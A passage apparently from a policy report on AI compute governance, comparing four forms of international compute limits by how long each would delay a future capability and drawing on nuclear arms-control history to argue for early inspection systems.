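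The nuclear arms race offers some support for both effects. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict nuclear tests in 1963, when the Americans were far ahead, but they limited the number of missile launchers only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had built missiles very quickly and roughly caught up. McGuire expects the opposite pattern for AI, with China bargaining seriously only after it falls further behind.

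The evidence is too thin to say which effect would be stronger for AI, but it does favor the two countries having a working inspection system before the gap closes. If the gap narrowed first, each country would have the strongest reason to hurry when it could not check what the other was doing.

### The four forms compared

The table applies each form of limit to the same example, a capability that is three years away if training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold independently of compute.

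| Form and example | Delay | Certainty | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity target: compute per unit of GDP may rise tenfold in five years | 2.1 years | Fairly low, since the permitted total changes with GDP | A loose ratio, revised GDP figures or a denominator that grows as fast as compute |
| Growth-rate cap: 0.2 OOM a year | 2.2 years | Moderate, since the total is known but algorithmic progress is not | Faster algorithms, a shift of chips from experiments to one large run, or a sudden end |
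| Deferred peak: compute stops growing after two years | 1.5 years | Low, since nobody knows the height of the peak | A rush before the date, or a one-year postponement |
| Fixed cap: compute stays at today's level | 4.4 years | Highest, since the total cannot rise | Faster algorithms, hidden chips, or a refusal to sign |

If all algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, the growth-rate cap would delay the capability by 7.5 years and the intensity target by about 6.6. A fixed cap or an early peak could delay it much longer in that case, because algorithmic progress would nearly stop. If algorithms instead improved tenfold a year regardless of compute, even the fixed cap would delay the capability by only 2.1 years. Researchers cannot count on a compute limit alone to produce a long delay until they know which case is closer to the truth.

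The fixed cap gives the longest delay under every assumption, but a trailing power would accept it only at a level that left room to catch up. If the cap first let the largest run grow tenfold, as China might ask, and developers scaled up to that level at the fivefold rate, the delay would fall from 4.4 years to 2.3, about the same as under the growth-rate cap. A peak date less than about 18 months away would delay the capability longer than the growth-rate cap, while one three years away would not delay it at all.
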